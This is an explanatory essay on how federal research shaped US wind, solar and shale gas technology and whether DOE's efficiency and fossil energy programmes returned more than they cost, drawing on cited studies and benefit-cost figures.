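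In their 2003 article "Bricolage versus breakthrough", Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe argued that the Danes succeeded in wind power through many small improvements shared among builders, owners and testers, whereas the Americans aimed for a breakthrough designed by engineers. Spending figures support their argument, since Denmark spent less than a tenth as much on public wind research as the United States did between the mid-1970s and late 1980s. Modern turbines are much bigger than MOD-5B, and the Americans were right that large turbines would eventually produce cheaper power, but wrong to think they could skip the sizes in between.

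American wind research was more useful once it turned from giant turbines to components. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, NREL's later blade designs produced up to 30 percent more electricity than earlier blades and became an industry standard.

### Learning curves

Many products get cheaper by a fairly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Economists call this relationship a learning curve. If the cost falls by a fraction r with each doubling, then after n doublings it is:

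cost = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

For solar modules, r has averaged around 20 percent, so each doubling reduces the cost to 80 percent of its previous level. The cost falls to 64 percent of the original after two doublings, about 33 percent after five, and about 10.7 percent after ten. A module that originally cost $5 a watt would cost about 54 cents a watt after ten doublings.

Ten doublings increase production about a thousandfold. Doublings come quickly while an industry is small, because going from 1 to 2 megawatts takes one small factory, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a large industry with many customers. Early purchases can therefore have a big effect on price for relatively little money.

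A learning curve does not explain why costs fall, though. They fall partly because workers and engineers learn from experience, but also because factories get bigger, laboratories invent better cells, and suppliers cut the price of materials. Lower prices also lead people to buy more modules, so causation runs both ways. The curve alone therefore cannot show how much cheaper modules would become if a government bought more of them.

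### Who made solar power cheap?

Nemet tried to separate the causes of the fall in solar module costs in a 2006 article, "Beyond the learning curve". He attributed 43 percent of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30 percent to higher efficiency and 12 percent to cheaper silicon. Experience in making modules explained these changes only weakly. Of the 16 main advances in cell efficiency that he identified, 10 came from universities and government laboratories, which did not make modules for sale.

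"Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules", a 2018 article by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, extended the analysis to 2012. They modelled how factors such as the amount of silicon, the module's efficiency and the size of the factory affect a module's cost, and calculated how much each change had lowered it. Public and private research together contributed most to the reduction over the whole period, but after 2001 larger factories became almost as important.

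Companies paid for much of the research because the market was growing, so their result does not mean that government laboratories did most of the research. The same study attributes about 60 percent of the cost decline to policies that expanded the market. It starts in 1980, so it misses the steep fall of the 1970s, when JPL had the most influence. Nemet's article also covered 1975 to 1979, but the factors he measured left most of the fall in those years unexplained. He pointed to the shift from satellite builders to customers on the ground as one reason for that fall.

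Nemet's 2019 history, *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, follows the technology from country to country. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and the federal programme of the 1970s made modules cheaper and more reliable. Japanese electronics companies kept production going in the 1980s by putting small cells in calculators and other products. In 1994 Japan began to subsidise solar panels on ordinary houses, which gave its manufacturers a reason to build larger factories.

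Germany created a much bigger market by passing a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners of solar panels, for 20 years, about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour supplied, several times the wholesale price. Chinese companies built factories to meet the new demand. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained at the University of New South Wales, founded Suntech in 2001, and other Australian-trained researchers joined or started rival firms. These companies bought production equipment from Western suppliers, later replaced much of it with cheaper Chinese machines, and built on a scale that JPL's planners had only hoped for.

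According to Wohlgemuth and Kurtz, world shipments of solar modules grew an average of 50 percent a year from 2004 to 2009, mainly because of incentives in Germany and other European countries. Forecasters expected shipments of about 16,000 megawatts in 2010, a thousand times the world's output in 1985.

Even so, the market reached JPL's price goal about a quarter of a century late. The 1985 target of $1.07 a watt equals about $1.90 in 2010 dollars, and the average price for large systems in 2010 was still $2.21. Prices fell below the target in 2011 and kept falling, to around 10 cents a watt by 2024.

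No country could easily have done all this alone. American research came first and gave later manufacturers a tested product to copy, but most of the fall in price from $5 a watt happened after Japan and Germany began paying for large numbers of panels and China began making them.

### What was the research worth?

DOE has paid outside analysts to compare the benefits of its renewable energy research with the cost. They use a method that Ruegg and Jordan developed in 2009, which covers economic, environmental, security and knowledge benefits. The analysts estimate what would have happened without the federal programme and credit the programme only with the difference. To keep the work manageable, they may measure the benefits of only a few successful technologies and compare them with the cost of the whole group of technologies, including the failures.

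Wiser and Millstein (2020), in *Evaluating the economic return to public wind energy research and development*, found that $3 billion of federal wind research since 1976 produced net benefits of $31.4 billion, with $18 of benefit for each dollar of cost. This ratio does not equal one total divided by the other because it uses discounted sums, which give less weight to later years. The benefits were mainly cheaper electricity and better health from cleaner air. Other methods and assumptions gave ratios between 7 and 21.

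The $3 billion covers all federal wind research, including the large turbines that failed, and the return was still high. But the ratio depends on how much of the fall in wind costs the analysts credit to American research, and Danish firms developed the design that most American wind farms use. Delta Research Co.'s earlier *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Evaluation of U.S. DOE Wind Energy R&D Program* also compared actual results with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme.

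Solar research had a lower measured return. In *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Evaluation of DOE Investment in Photovoltaic Energy Systems*, O'Connor, Loomis and Braun (2010) estimated roughly two dollars of benefit for each dollar spent, discounting future sums at 7 percent a year. They relied on interviews with company executives and scientists about how the industry would have developed without federal help. People who received public money may overrate its importance, although few others know the history as well. Most of the world's solar panels have been installed since 2010, so a study done today could find a much larger benefit, or find that research from the 1970s contributed little to that growth.

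### Did the cuts delay cheap solar power?

Hayes believes the country lost decades. Carter had set a goal of getting 20 percent of the nation's energy from renewable sources by 2000, and Hayes told an interviewer that "the math says we could have done it".

The cuts broke up research teams, closed JPL's test sites and left the photovoltaic programme with half the money its planners had requested. Improvements in efficiency were one of the main reasons costs fell, and most of them came from public laboratories and universities. Steadier funding would probably have produced some of those improvements sooner.

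But better cells would still have needed buyers. If modules started at $5 a watt in 1985 and the price fell 20 percent with each doubling of total production, reaching JPL's $1.07 target would have taken about seven doublings, or 120 times as many modules as the world had made by 1985. If the 1985 total was about 100 megawatts, customers would have had to buy another 12,000 megawatts. The modules alone would have cost about $18 billion in 1985 dollars. That is $5.5 billion more than the same modules would cost at the target price, and more than 20 times what the government spent on the whole JPL project. Installation would have added a great deal to the cost.

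Callaghan and McDonald calculated that even with modules at the target price, solar electricity would cost about 26 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1985 dollars. DOE thought that solar plants would have to produce it for 17 cents to interest utilities in the 1990s, so it wanted modules that were more efficient and lasted 30 years instead of 20.

Cheap oil made it harder to argue for large purchases of solar panels, but solar power could do little to solve the oil problem anyway. JPL estimated that 1,000 megawatts of panels would save utilities about 4 million barrels of oil a year, roughly what the United States imported in a day. That capacity was more than 60 times the world's production in 1985.

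Supporters of the lost-years argument can reply that the government could have created the market, as Congress had planned. The Solar Photovoltaic Energy Research, Development, and Demonstration Act of 1978 aimed to double American production every year for ten years, to about 2,000 megawatts a year, and to cut the price of an installed system to $1 a watt by 1988. The plan fit the learning curve, in which costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production. Japan and Germany later showed that governments could build up an industry by paying for solar panels.

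That reply is a reasonable argument for a large, lasting programme of purchases, but a weaker one for restoring the research budget alone. It also depends on factories in the 1980s being able to expand as quickly as Chinese ones did after 2000, even though the earlier factories had less efficient cells and more expensive equipment. A steady research budget might have brought cheap solar power forward by a few years. To gain a decade or more, the United States would probably have had to spend billions of dollars on panels while oil was cheap, before climate change had become a reason to buy them.

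The cuts hurt American manufacturers more clearly than they hurt the technology. JPL had published its methods, so foreign companies could use them while the American market stayed small. ARCO Solar, a subsidiary of the American oil company Atlantic Richfield, had built some of the world's largest solar power plants in California. Around 1990 Atlantic Richfield sold it to Siemens of Germany.

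## Did federal research lead to the shale gas boom?

Federal research helped start the shale gas boom, but private companies made most of the advances that turned shale into a major source of gas. The government surveyed the eastern shales, tested ways to crack them and helped develop a method of tracking the cracks. A Texas company, Mitchell Energy, then spent 17 years and about $250 million learning to produce gas from a different shale. According to Wang and Xue (2014), shale supplied 1.6 percent of American natural gas in 2000 and 40.4 percent in 2012.

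### Why is it hard to get gas out of shale?

In an ordinary gas field, gas has moved out of the rock where it formed and collected in a more porous rock, such as sandstone, and it flows out when a well is drilled there. Shale is often the rock where the gas formed. It can hold a great deal of gas, but its pores connect so poorly that little reaches a well unless the well crosses natural cracks.

*Unconventional* (Soeder, 2016), a history by a Department of Energy scientist, describes a gunsmith who dug a shale gas well by hand at Fredonia, New York, in 1821. Commercial production stayed small and mostly confined to places with unusual natural cracks, such as the Big Sandy field in Kentucky.

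Hydraulic fracturing creates new cracks in rock by pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure. The sand holds the cracks open so gas can flow through them. Companies had fractured limestone and sandstone this way since the 1940s.

A horizontal well reaches much more shale than a vertical one. The shale layer is often only a few dozen metres thick, so a vertical well soon passes through it. A horizontal well turns and follows the layer for hundreds of metres, and engineers can fracture the rock along it in ten or more places. Soeder reports that a horizontal well in the Marcellus Shale of Pennsylvania costs two to three times as much as a vertical one but can produce three to four times as much gas at first.

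Microseismic mapping shows where the cracks have gone. Rock gives off tiny tremors as it splits, and sensors in a nearby well record them. Engineers use the recordings to work out the height, length and direction of the cracks, so they can avoid breaking into water-filled rock below the shale.

### The Eastern Gas Shales Project

The country was short of natural gas as well as oil in the 1970s. According to *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013), price ceilings on gas sold across state lines had encouraged people to use it and discouraged companies from looking for more. Deliveries fell short of what had been promised by an amount equal to 12 percent of interstate demand in 1973 and 30 percent in 1975.

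ERDA started the Eastern Gas Shales Project in 1976, and DOE ran it from 1978 to 1992. It covered Devonian shales in the Appalachian, Michigan and Illinois basins. Most producers there were small companies that used simple methods. Their wells averaged only about 50,000 cubic feet of gas a day, according to Schubert's *UGR* (2014), a record of the project's early work.

*Case Studies for the Fossil Energy Program*, part of the National Research Council's 2001 review, puts DOE's spending on the project at $137 million in 1999 dollars, about two-thirds of it spent in 1978–82. ERDA had already spent more than $20 million. DOE spent about 15 times as much on large demonstrations of turning coal directly into liquid fuel.

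The project's scientists first had to find out what the shale contained. Drilling crews cut long cylinders of rock, called cores, and marked them so scientists could tell which way the natural cracks ran. Field workers sealed samples in steel cans within two hours, while gas was still bubbling out. The Department of Energy paper *DOE's Early Investment in Shale Gas Technology Producing Results Today* (2011) reports that 35 wells yielded more than 25,000 feet of core. Researchers used the core to make the first public estimates of how much gas companies could recover from the Huron shales of West Virginia, Ohio and Kentucky. The USGS, the federal geological survey, helped build computer files of the project's well and rock data.

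The project and private companies also shared the cost of testing new techniques. In its first four years the project supported more than 50 trials of fracturing with foam, which needed 75 to 90 percent less water than ordinary water fracturing. By 1979 foam was the preferred commercial method in Devonian shale. The project also tried massive hydraulic fracturing, in which crews use much more fluid and sand to make cracks hundreds of metres long. In 1986 DOE and its partners drilled a 2,000-foot horizontal well in West Virginia and fractured seven sections of it separately. They had completed three more horizontal wells by 1992.

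Microseismic mapping came from other federal programmes. Los Alamos National Laboratory studied it in the 1970s for geothermal energy, and Sandia National Laboratories developed receivers for it. In the 1980s DOE used the method at a test site in Colorado, as part of its research on gas trapped in dense sandstone.

### The Gas Research Institute and the tax credit

The gas industry founded the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in 1976. Until 1998, all of its funding came from a surcharge on interstate gas sales. Federal regulators had to approve the surcharge, so the money was neither ordinary federal spending nor voluntary private investment. GRI's annual budget rose from about $40 million in 1978 to an average of $200 million in the 1990s. Only about 15 percent of the 1990s budget went to finding and producing gas.

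The institute worked with DOE on the eastern shales and ran its own programme on Michigan's Antrim shale from 1989 to 1995. It also helped turn microseismic mapping into a commercial service. When DOE ended its research on gas from coal seams in 1982, the institute continued that work until 1996.

Congress gave producers a much larger subsidy in 1980, through a tax credit for gas from shale, coal seams and other difficult sources. For Devonian shale, the credit began at 52 cents per thousand cubic feet and reached 94 cents in 1992. Gas usually sold for $1.50 to $2.50 at the well, so at a price of $2, the 1992 credit was worth nearly half as much as the gas. Companies had to start drilling a well by the end of 1992 to qualify, but could then claim the credit on its gas until the end of 2002.

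The credit cost about $10 billion, according to an estimate in MPR News' *Decades of federal dollars helped fuel gas boom* (2012). Part of that went to gas from coal seams and dense sandstone, so the subsidy for shale was smaller.

The table lists the main steps and who paid for them. The DOE research figures are in 1999 dollars. The western sandstone figure comes from the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Fossil Energy Programs* (2001), a chapter of the same review.

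| Step | Years | Public money | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Gas Shales Project | 1976–92 | More than $20 million from ERDA; $137 million from DOE | About $30 million from GRI |
| Western sandstone research, including fracture mapping | From the late 1970s | $185 million from DOE | About $9 million from industry |
| Tax credit for all unconventional gas | 1980–2002 | About $10 billion | – |
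| Mitchell Energy's work in the Barnett shale | 1981–97 | Limited tax and pricing benefits; some help from a national laboratory | About $250 million from Mitchell; some help from GRI |
| Horizontal wells in the Barnett after Mitchell's sale | From 2002 | No direct federal funding identified | Devon Energy and its competitors |

### How Mitchell Energy made the Barnett pay

Mitchell Energy drilled its first well into the Barnett shale, near Fort Worth, in 1981. It was then the largest gas producer in North Texas, but it expected its shallower fields to decline. It needed gas for its processing plant and for a long-term contract with a pipeline company. The contract paid well above the market price, which helped the company afford experiments. The early wells also passed through shallower rock that held gas, so the company could produce from that rock if the shale yielded too little.

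Mitchell Energy had already worked with the government. In 1978, with financial help from DOE, it carried out what was then the largest hydraulic fracturing job in dense sandstone. Soeder reports that it also joined the Eastern Gas Shales Project that year to drill and core wells in Ohio. Its engineers at first treated the Barnett like the Devonian shales and fractured it with foam, but this worked poorly. By 1986 they had switched to massive fracturing with water thickened by a gel.

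The company deepened 41 wells to the Barnett between 1981 and 1986 and set up 20 of them to produce from it. In 1987 the company considered only one of those 20 commercially viable.

That year its engineers suggested asking GRI for help. George Mitchell, the company's founder, put this off because he was still leasing land and feared that publicity would attract competitors. The company worked with the institute in the 1990s, with mixed results. A joint horizontal well in 1991 introduced the company to a type of drilling motor that it later used regularly. But a joint study that year underestimated the gas in the Barnett by a factor of at least 2.5, and attempts at microseismic mapping failed in 1995 and 1997.

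The breakthrough came from using cheaper ingredients. In 1996 a well fractured with very little gel produced an unusually large amount of gas. Mitchell's engineers then studied a method Union Pacific had used in an East Texas sandstone, which required large amounts of water, little sand and no thick gel. They began testing this "slick water" method in the Barnett in 1997. It cut the cost of fracturing by about half, and the wells produced as much gas at first as those fractured with gel, and more later. Thin fluid can enter smaller cracks than gel can, so it opens more of the rock. Companies had often fractured with water in the 1950s, before gels became popular.

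Devon Energy bought Mitchell Energy for $3.5 billion in January 2002. Mitchell had drilled more than 800 vertical wells in the Barnett but attempted only four horizontal ones. Devon drilled five horizontal wells that year. The three in the easiest rock initially produced more than 3.5 times as much as Mitchell's recent vertical wells. After Texas regulators published the results in July 2003, 25 other companies applied to drill more than 100 horizontal wells that year.

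The price of gas had risen from about $2 per thousand cubic feet in 1998–99 to more than $5 for most of 2003–08. Companies now had a workable method and a strong reason to use it. Shale's share of American gas production rose from 4.1 percent in 2005 to 23.1 percent in 2010.

### The case for federal research

The Breakthrough Institute, a California research organisation, argues that public research made the boom possible. *Where the Shale Gas Revolution Came From* (Trembath, Jenkins and colleagues, 2012) cites federal involvement at every stage, from the first surveys to drilling trials and the tax credit. It quotes Dan Steward, a former Mitchell Energy vice president: "DOE started it, and other people took the ball and ran with it."

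Their argument is strongest for the early years, when the small companies working in the eastern shales could not afford a research programme of this size. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Surprising History of Energy Tech Innovation* quotes an analyst who concluded that DOE probably did not displace research that companies would otherwise have done.

The project's data was also useful long after the project ended. In 2005 Range Resources drilled a disappointing well in Pennsylvania, aiming for rock below the Marcellus Shale. Its geologist, Bill Zagorski, later realised that the well had shown signs of gas in the Marcellus itself. He read old DOE papers and project reports, then persuaded the company to try again. In 2007 one of its horizontal wells began producing 4.9 million cubic feet a day, almost 100 times the old average for eastern shale wells.

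The claim that federal technology produced Mitchell's breakthrough is weaker. Trembath and colleagues write that the company had already demonstrated horizontal wells with several fractures before it perfected slick water. Wang and Krupnick show that Mitchell had drilled only one horizontal well by then, and that slick water succeeded in vertical wells. Trembath and colleagues also say that drillers were blind without microseismic mapping, but Mitchell succeeded with slick water after its two attempts at mapping had failed. Mapping mattered more after 2002, when companies needed to keep the fractures from horizontal wells inside the shale.

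Trembath and colleagues also note that Russia, China, Poland and other countries had shale and active oil industries but did not develop shale gas first. They attribute the difference to public research. But the United States also had private mineral rights, many large independent gas companies and an extensive pipeline network, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of research.

### The case for private enterprise

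Critics give most of the credit to Mitchell's persistence and to American markets. Physics Today's *What was the federal role in starting the shale gas revolution* quotes one writer who called the use of horizontal drilling and fracturing in shale "largely a product of American entrepreneurship in the past decade".

Mineral rights help explain why Mitchell Energy paid for research that its competitors could copy. In the United States, landowners generally own the gas beneath their property and can lease the right to extract it. Mitchell could patent few of its methods, but it could lease land cheaply before others knew the shale was valuable. Its leases became more valuable once the methods worked, and its shareholders profited when Devon bought the company. This weakens the usual argument that firms cannot capture enough of the gains from research to justify paying for it.

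The tax credit had little influence on Mitchell. The Barnett is younger than the Devonian shales, and the company registered it as dense sandstone, or "tight gas", which received less generous treatment. New wells stopped qualifying after 1992, and drilling for unconventional gas fell nationally, but Mitchell more than doubled the number of Barnett wells it drilled each year.

Horizontal drilling also owed much more to the oil industry than to DOE. The French company Elf Aquitaine showed in the early 1980s that the technique could succeed commercially, and in 1990 more than 99 percent of American horizontal wells were in oil formations. Soeder credits much of the later progress to oil companies working in deep water, which wanted to reach several reservoirs without moving an expensive platform.

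But private enterprise does not fully explain why the work began. Mineral rights existed long before 1976, and the large oil companies had money but preferred easier fields. Investors financed Mitchell's company as a whole rather than seeking out its shale experiments, and its other businesses covered the experiments' losses. High prices explain why the method spread so quickly after 2002, but Mitchell's engineers found it when gas was cheap.

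### What can the studies prove?

In a case study, the National Research Council credited DOE with half of the additional shale gas from the Appalachian Basin and a tenth of that from the Michigan and Fort Worth basins. It estimated the economic benefit at about $600 million, roughly four times the programme's cost. But the percentages were judgements, and the Council did not explain which federal methods had helped in the Fort Worth Basin, where the Barnett lies and where the project had done no work.

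The study also came before the boom. It cited a forecast that shale would produce 800 billion cubic feet in 2010. By early 2011 production exceeded 8 billion cubic feet a day, or about 2,900 billion a year. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme paid for itself through modest production in the east, but it does not show how much DOE contributed to the later boom. The council's chapter described DOE's role in this work as "significant", which it had defined as "an important role but not critical to the success of the program".

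The independent histories fit that description. Wang and Krupnick conclude that federal policy planted the seed of the boom and that Mitchell played the main part in the Barnett, but they do not try to measure either contribution. Golden and Wiseman (2014) also credit a combination of technology, private investment and government policy, and find that patents played only a modest part. Anadon, Gallagher and Holdren, in *Rescue U.S. Energy Innovation*, call shale gas perhaps the most striking success of public-private cooperation, but they cite the Breakthrough Institute's report, so their view adds little independent evidence.

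### How long did it take, and who kept going?

About 22 years passed between ERDA's first spending on the project and Mitchell's success with slick water in 1997–98. The large rise in national output came after 2005, nearly 30 years after the project began.

DOE's spending on the eastern shales fell from about $18 million a year in 1978–82 to less than $5 million a year in 1983–92, in 1999 dollars. No single sponsor replaced it. GRI funded some of the research, Mitchell Energy paid for trial and error in Texas, and oil companies improved horizontal drilling for their own purposes. Mitchell also cut back when prices fell in 1986, but it continued after losing its favourable pipeline contract in 1995, partly because its drilling rigs and processing plant would otherwise have stood idle.

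Research alone probably would not have brought the boom forward by a decade, because horizontal drilling did not become commercially viable even for oil until the late 1980s, and gas stayed cheap until 2000. More federal money might still have produced reliable microseismic mapping before 1999, or a better estimate of the gas in the Barnett. Mitchell did not correct its own estimate until 1999, after hiring a geologist who knew of Chevron's higher figures, and then began fracturing a part of the shale it had ignored.

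## Did the benefits exceed the cost?

Federal research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels between 1978 and 2000 probably returned more than it cost. But nearly three-quarters of the measured economic gain came from three building technologies, on which the Department of Energy spent less than $12 million in total. The department's fossil energy programmes from the crisis years returned little more than half their cost.

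These estimates come from *Energy Research at DOE: Was It Worth It?*, a 2001 National Research Council study. The House subcommittee that controlled the budgets for efficiency and fossil energy research ordered it. Renewable energy came under a different subcommittee, so the study left it out, along with nuclear power. The two programmes it covered had received only about a quarter of the department's energy research spending since 1978.

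The Council appointed a committee, which examined 39 programmes. The 22 fossil energy programmes accounted for 73 percent of the $15 billion that Congress had given the fossil energy office for RD&D. The 17 efficiency programmes accounted for only about a fifth of the $7.3 billion efficiency budget. Sums here and below are in 1999 dollars unless stated otherwise.

### What counted as a benefit?

The committee sorted benefits into a "benefits matrix" with rows for economic, environmental and security benefits. An economic benefit was a cheaper or larger supply of goods and services at market prices. An environmental benefit was an improvement beyond what regulations already required, so a cheaper way to meet an existing pollution limit counted as economic. A security benefit was a lower risk of an event such as an oil price shock, or less damage from it.

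The columns reflected how certain the benefit was:

| Class | What qualified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | A finished technology that pays under present conditions | Electronic ballasts for fluorescent lamps |
| Option | A finished technology that would pay if conditions changed | Turning coal into gas and then into liquid fuel, if oil stayed well above $30 or $40 a barrel |
| Knowledge | Useful results from work that is unfinished, has failed or will never pay | Magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity from hot gas in a magnetic field |

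The committee put dollar values mainly on realized benefits and described most of the others in words. Its totals therefore leave out much of the value of research that produced knowledge or insurance. The committee acknowledged in the National Research Council's appendix on method that the totals also favour older projects, whose products had been on sale long enough to save people money.

### How much credit did the department get?

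The committee compared each technology with the next best alternative that a buyer could already get. For example, it compared a new type of coal plant with the best plant on the market rather than the average old one. It also assumed that, without the department, someone else would have brought a successful technology to market five years later. It counted savings over the whole working life of equipment that people had installed or would probably install by 2005, so its "realized" benefits included some forecasts.

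The five-year rule matters a great deal. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a device saves $100 over its life, and that sales start at 1 million in the first year and rise by 1 million each year. Over ten years people buy 55 million devices. If sales had started five years later, people would have bought only 15 million by the same date. The department gets credit for the difference:

(55 − 15) million × $100 = $4 billion

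Assuming a two-year delay would reduce the credit to only $1.9 billion. Nobody can observe what the delay would have been. The committee chose five years as a cautious standard that it could apply to every case.

It subtracted private research costs where these were known, and the extra cost of buying the new equipment. It did not count jobs, since the government would also have created jobs by spending the same money on something else. It added sums from different years without discounting the later ones.

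Industry and other agencies had contributed to most of the technologies, and the committee found no reliable way to divide the credit. In the National Academies' *Framework for the Study*, a chapter of the same report, it listed the 22 most important advances in fossil energy and efficiency since 1978 and judged the department's contribution influential or dominant in nine.

### Which technologies produced most of the gain?

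The committee estimated that the efficiency programmes it reviewed had saved about $30 billion. Three technologies for buildings account for almost all of it, according to figures from the National Research Council:

| Technology | Department's research cost | Net savings before the five-year rule | Net savings credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator compressors | $1.6 million | $9 billion | $7 billion |
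| Electronic lamp ballasts | $6 million | $32 billion | $15 billion |
| Coated windows | $4 million | $37 billion | $8 billion |
| Total | $11.6 million | $78 billion | $30 billion |

The compressor, which pumps refrigerant, uses much of a refrigerator's electricity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee hired a manufacturer, Columbus Products Company, to improve it. A prototype with 13 changes, including better valves, was 44 percent more efficient than the usual compressor of the late 1970s. Improved compressors went on sale in 1981.

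The average new refrigerator used 1,365 kilowatt-hours a year in 1979 and 916 in 1990. On the advice of two experts, the committee attributed half of the fall to better compressors. It assumed that a refrigerator would last 20 years and that the better compressor added $85 to the price. If electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a figure chosen here for illustration, the buyer of a 1990 model saves:

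½ × (1,365 − 916) × 20 × $0.08 − $85 = about $274

The committee thought $85 was probably too high, because the improvements cost the manufacturer only $3 to $8 per compressor.

Electronic ballasts were harder to bring to market. A ballast starts a fluorescent lamp and then limits the current. Magnetic ballasts run the lamp at the frequency of the power line, while electronic ones run it at about a thousand times that frequency and use about 25 percent less energy. Two companies had nearly 90 percent of the market for magnetic ballasts, and switching to electronic ones would have meant scrapping factories they had not yet paid off.

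None of the major ballast makers bid for the department's research contracts, so it funded three small firms. One of the two dominant companies then acquired the technology from a small firm and kept it off the market, according to the National Research Council's case study. The small firm regained partial control of the technology in 1990, after six years of litigation and a $26 million damages award. By about 2000, electronic ballasts made up 40 percent of sales.

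Electronic ballasts are the study's best evidence that federal money changed what companies did. The established manufacturers had considered and rejected them in the 1970s. The committee doubted that anyone would have made them as early without the department, and thought they might never have been made. Its $15 billion estimate of the benefits works out to about $3 billion for each year of assumed delay.

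Coated windows, usually called low-emissivity or low-e windows, have a thin transparent layer that reflects heat back into the room. The department estimated their value without comparing them to the next best window, and the five-year rule cut that estimate by nearly four-fifths, to $8 billion. This figure covers only home heating and excludes savings on air conditioning and in commercial buildings.

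All three technologies served the building market, which was too fragmented to organise much research of its own. When landlords paid for better windows or lights, the savings often went to their tenants. This could also have kept people from buying the new products once they were available.

### How did efficiency standards multiply the effect?

Efficiency standards made manufacturers sell more efficient products even to buyers who had no interest in energy. Refrigerators show how research and regulation worked together. In the late 1970s the Department of Energy spent about $772,000 on work that included demonstrating a full-featured refrigerator using 60 percent less electricity than comparable models. California set efficiency standards, and manufacturers facing different rules in different states asked for national ones. Congress set national standards in the National Appliance Energy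 Conservation Act of 1987.

The department then issued refrigerator standards in 1990, 1993 and 2001. Each required about 30 percent less electricity than the average model used when the department adopted it. If each cut started from the level the previous standard had set, the three together would leave about a third of the original consumption:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

The average refrigerator's electricity use quadrupled between 1947 and 1974. By 2001 it had fallen by more than two-thirds, although refrigerators had become larger.

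Each standard depended on evidence that manufacturers could meet it at a reasonable cost. *From the Lab to the Marketplace*, published by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), describes the laboratory's role in supplying the engineering and economic analysis (LBNL, 1995). Efficient models already on sale also showed regulators what was feasible, even if few people bought them. Once the rules tightened, companies had a reason to develop better models.

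The committee put the savings from refrigerator standards at $15 billion for the period after 1990, but did not include this sum in the $30 billion. Research contributed to the savings, but the law made every manufacturer comply, so nobody can say how much research alone would have saved.

Standards did not always need new research. Fuel economy standards helped double the mileage of new cars in about a decade, and manufacturers met them largely with existing technology. The department's transport research received the largest share of the efficiency budget but had little to do with the improvement. Five states regulated ballasts between 1983 and 1989, but the standards were weak enough that manufacturers could comply by improving magnetic ballasts, so the rules did not speed up the switch to electronic ones.

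### Why did the early fossil programmes lose money?

The fossil programmes that the committee reviewed returned $3.4 billion on $6.0 billion spent in fiscal 1978–85, or 57 cents per dollar. The study's summary labels this period 1978–86. The programmes of 1986–2000 returned $7.4 billion on $4.5 billion, or about $1.60 per dollar. Grouping the figures from the National Research Council by type of research shows where the gains and losses came from (in billions of 1999 dollars):

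| Type of research | Cost, 1978–85 | Benefit, 1978–85 | Cost, 1986–2000 | Benefit, 1986–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas, including oil shale | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Coal conversion and combustion | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pollution and waste | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Power generation | 1.2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

The first benefit column adds up to slightly more than $3.4 billion because of rounding.

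Oil and gas research produced benefits worth several times its cost, even in the crisis years. It developed methods that companies already drilling could adopt quickly. Most of the money went to coal, including the large synthetic fuel projects, and produced much smaller measured returns.

The committee attributed the later improvement to a calmer atmosphere and better management. It thought officials in the 1970s had rushed technologies into demonstration before they were ready. One of its examples is magnetohydrodynamics, for which the department began testing large components despite serious doubts about their cost and complexity. The department eventually spent more than $1 billion, partly because Congress kept funding the work after the department stopped requesting money.

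But better management explains only part of the change. Coal conversion and power generation programmes still cost $3.5 billion after 1985, and the committee counted no realized economic benefits from them. The overall return rose because less money went to those programmes and because a small amount of pollution research appeared to be extremely valuable.

The largest benefit from that research, worth $3 billion, came from studies of coal ash and other waste that helped persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it did not need stricter disposal rules. Without that benefit, the later programmes would have returned $4.4 billion on $4.5 billion of spending. Avoiding a costly rule is a gain only if the rule was unnecessary. The EPA adopted national rules for coal ash disposal in 2015, seven years after a large spill at Kingston, Tennessee.

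The committee also considered cost sharing with industry a strong sign of success, since companies that pay part of the bill have a reason to want a usable product. Its own figures only weakly support this. Companies paid 87 percent of the cost of the oil shale work and 48 percent of the cost of turning coal directly into liquid fuel, and neither produced a realized economic benefit. They paid 5 percent of the cost of research on gas in western sandstone, which returned more than four times what the government spent on it.

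### How much were the environmental benefits worth?

The National Research Council valued the environmental benefits at $64 billion to $90 billion, more than all the economic benefits combined. Nearly all of this came from lower emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and acid rain. The committee estimated a cut of about 26 million tonnes and valued each tonne at $2,300 of avoided damage:

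26 million × $2,300 = about $60 billion

The committee chose a cautious price, from the bottom of a range that ran up to $11,000 a tonne, but it was not cautious about how much credit it gave the department. The estimate also covers the work of industry and the EPA, and the department spent only $67 million on controlling nitrogen oxides. Most of the coal plants that installed cleaner burners used designs that the department had little part in developing.

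The published totals also differ slightly. The fossil and efficiency tables add up to about $63 billion to $80 billion, while the study's summary gives $60 billion to $90 billion. The figures are good evidence that cleaner coal plants prevented a great deal of damage, but they do not show how much of that was due to the department's research, so dividing them by the department's budget would be misleading.

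### Does the verdict depend on a few successes?

The committee called the largest successes "home runs" and noted that industrial research also gets most of its return from a few projects. Even without ballasts, the most valuable technology, the efficiency programme produced about $15 billion in benefits against $7.3 billion in costs. Compressors alone would roughly cover the whole efficiency budget. Without any of the three largest successes, however, the realized economic benefits fall to about $0.4 billion.

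The comparison is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out any benefits from the four-fifths of efficiency spending that the committee did not examine. But multiplying the $30 billion by five would be a mistake, because the committee chose cases it considered representative, not a random sample, and its members already knew the programmes well. The building cases, which include all three big successes, covered only 5 percent of the buildings budget.

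International Information Programs' *National Research Council Survey on U.S. Energy Efficiency Programs* (2001) reported headline figures of $40 billion in benefits and $13 billion in costs, counting only the programmes that the committee reviewed. The two offices spent about $22 billion in total, and the benefits were still nearly twice that amount. Without the three building technologies, the benefits would have been about half of the total spending.

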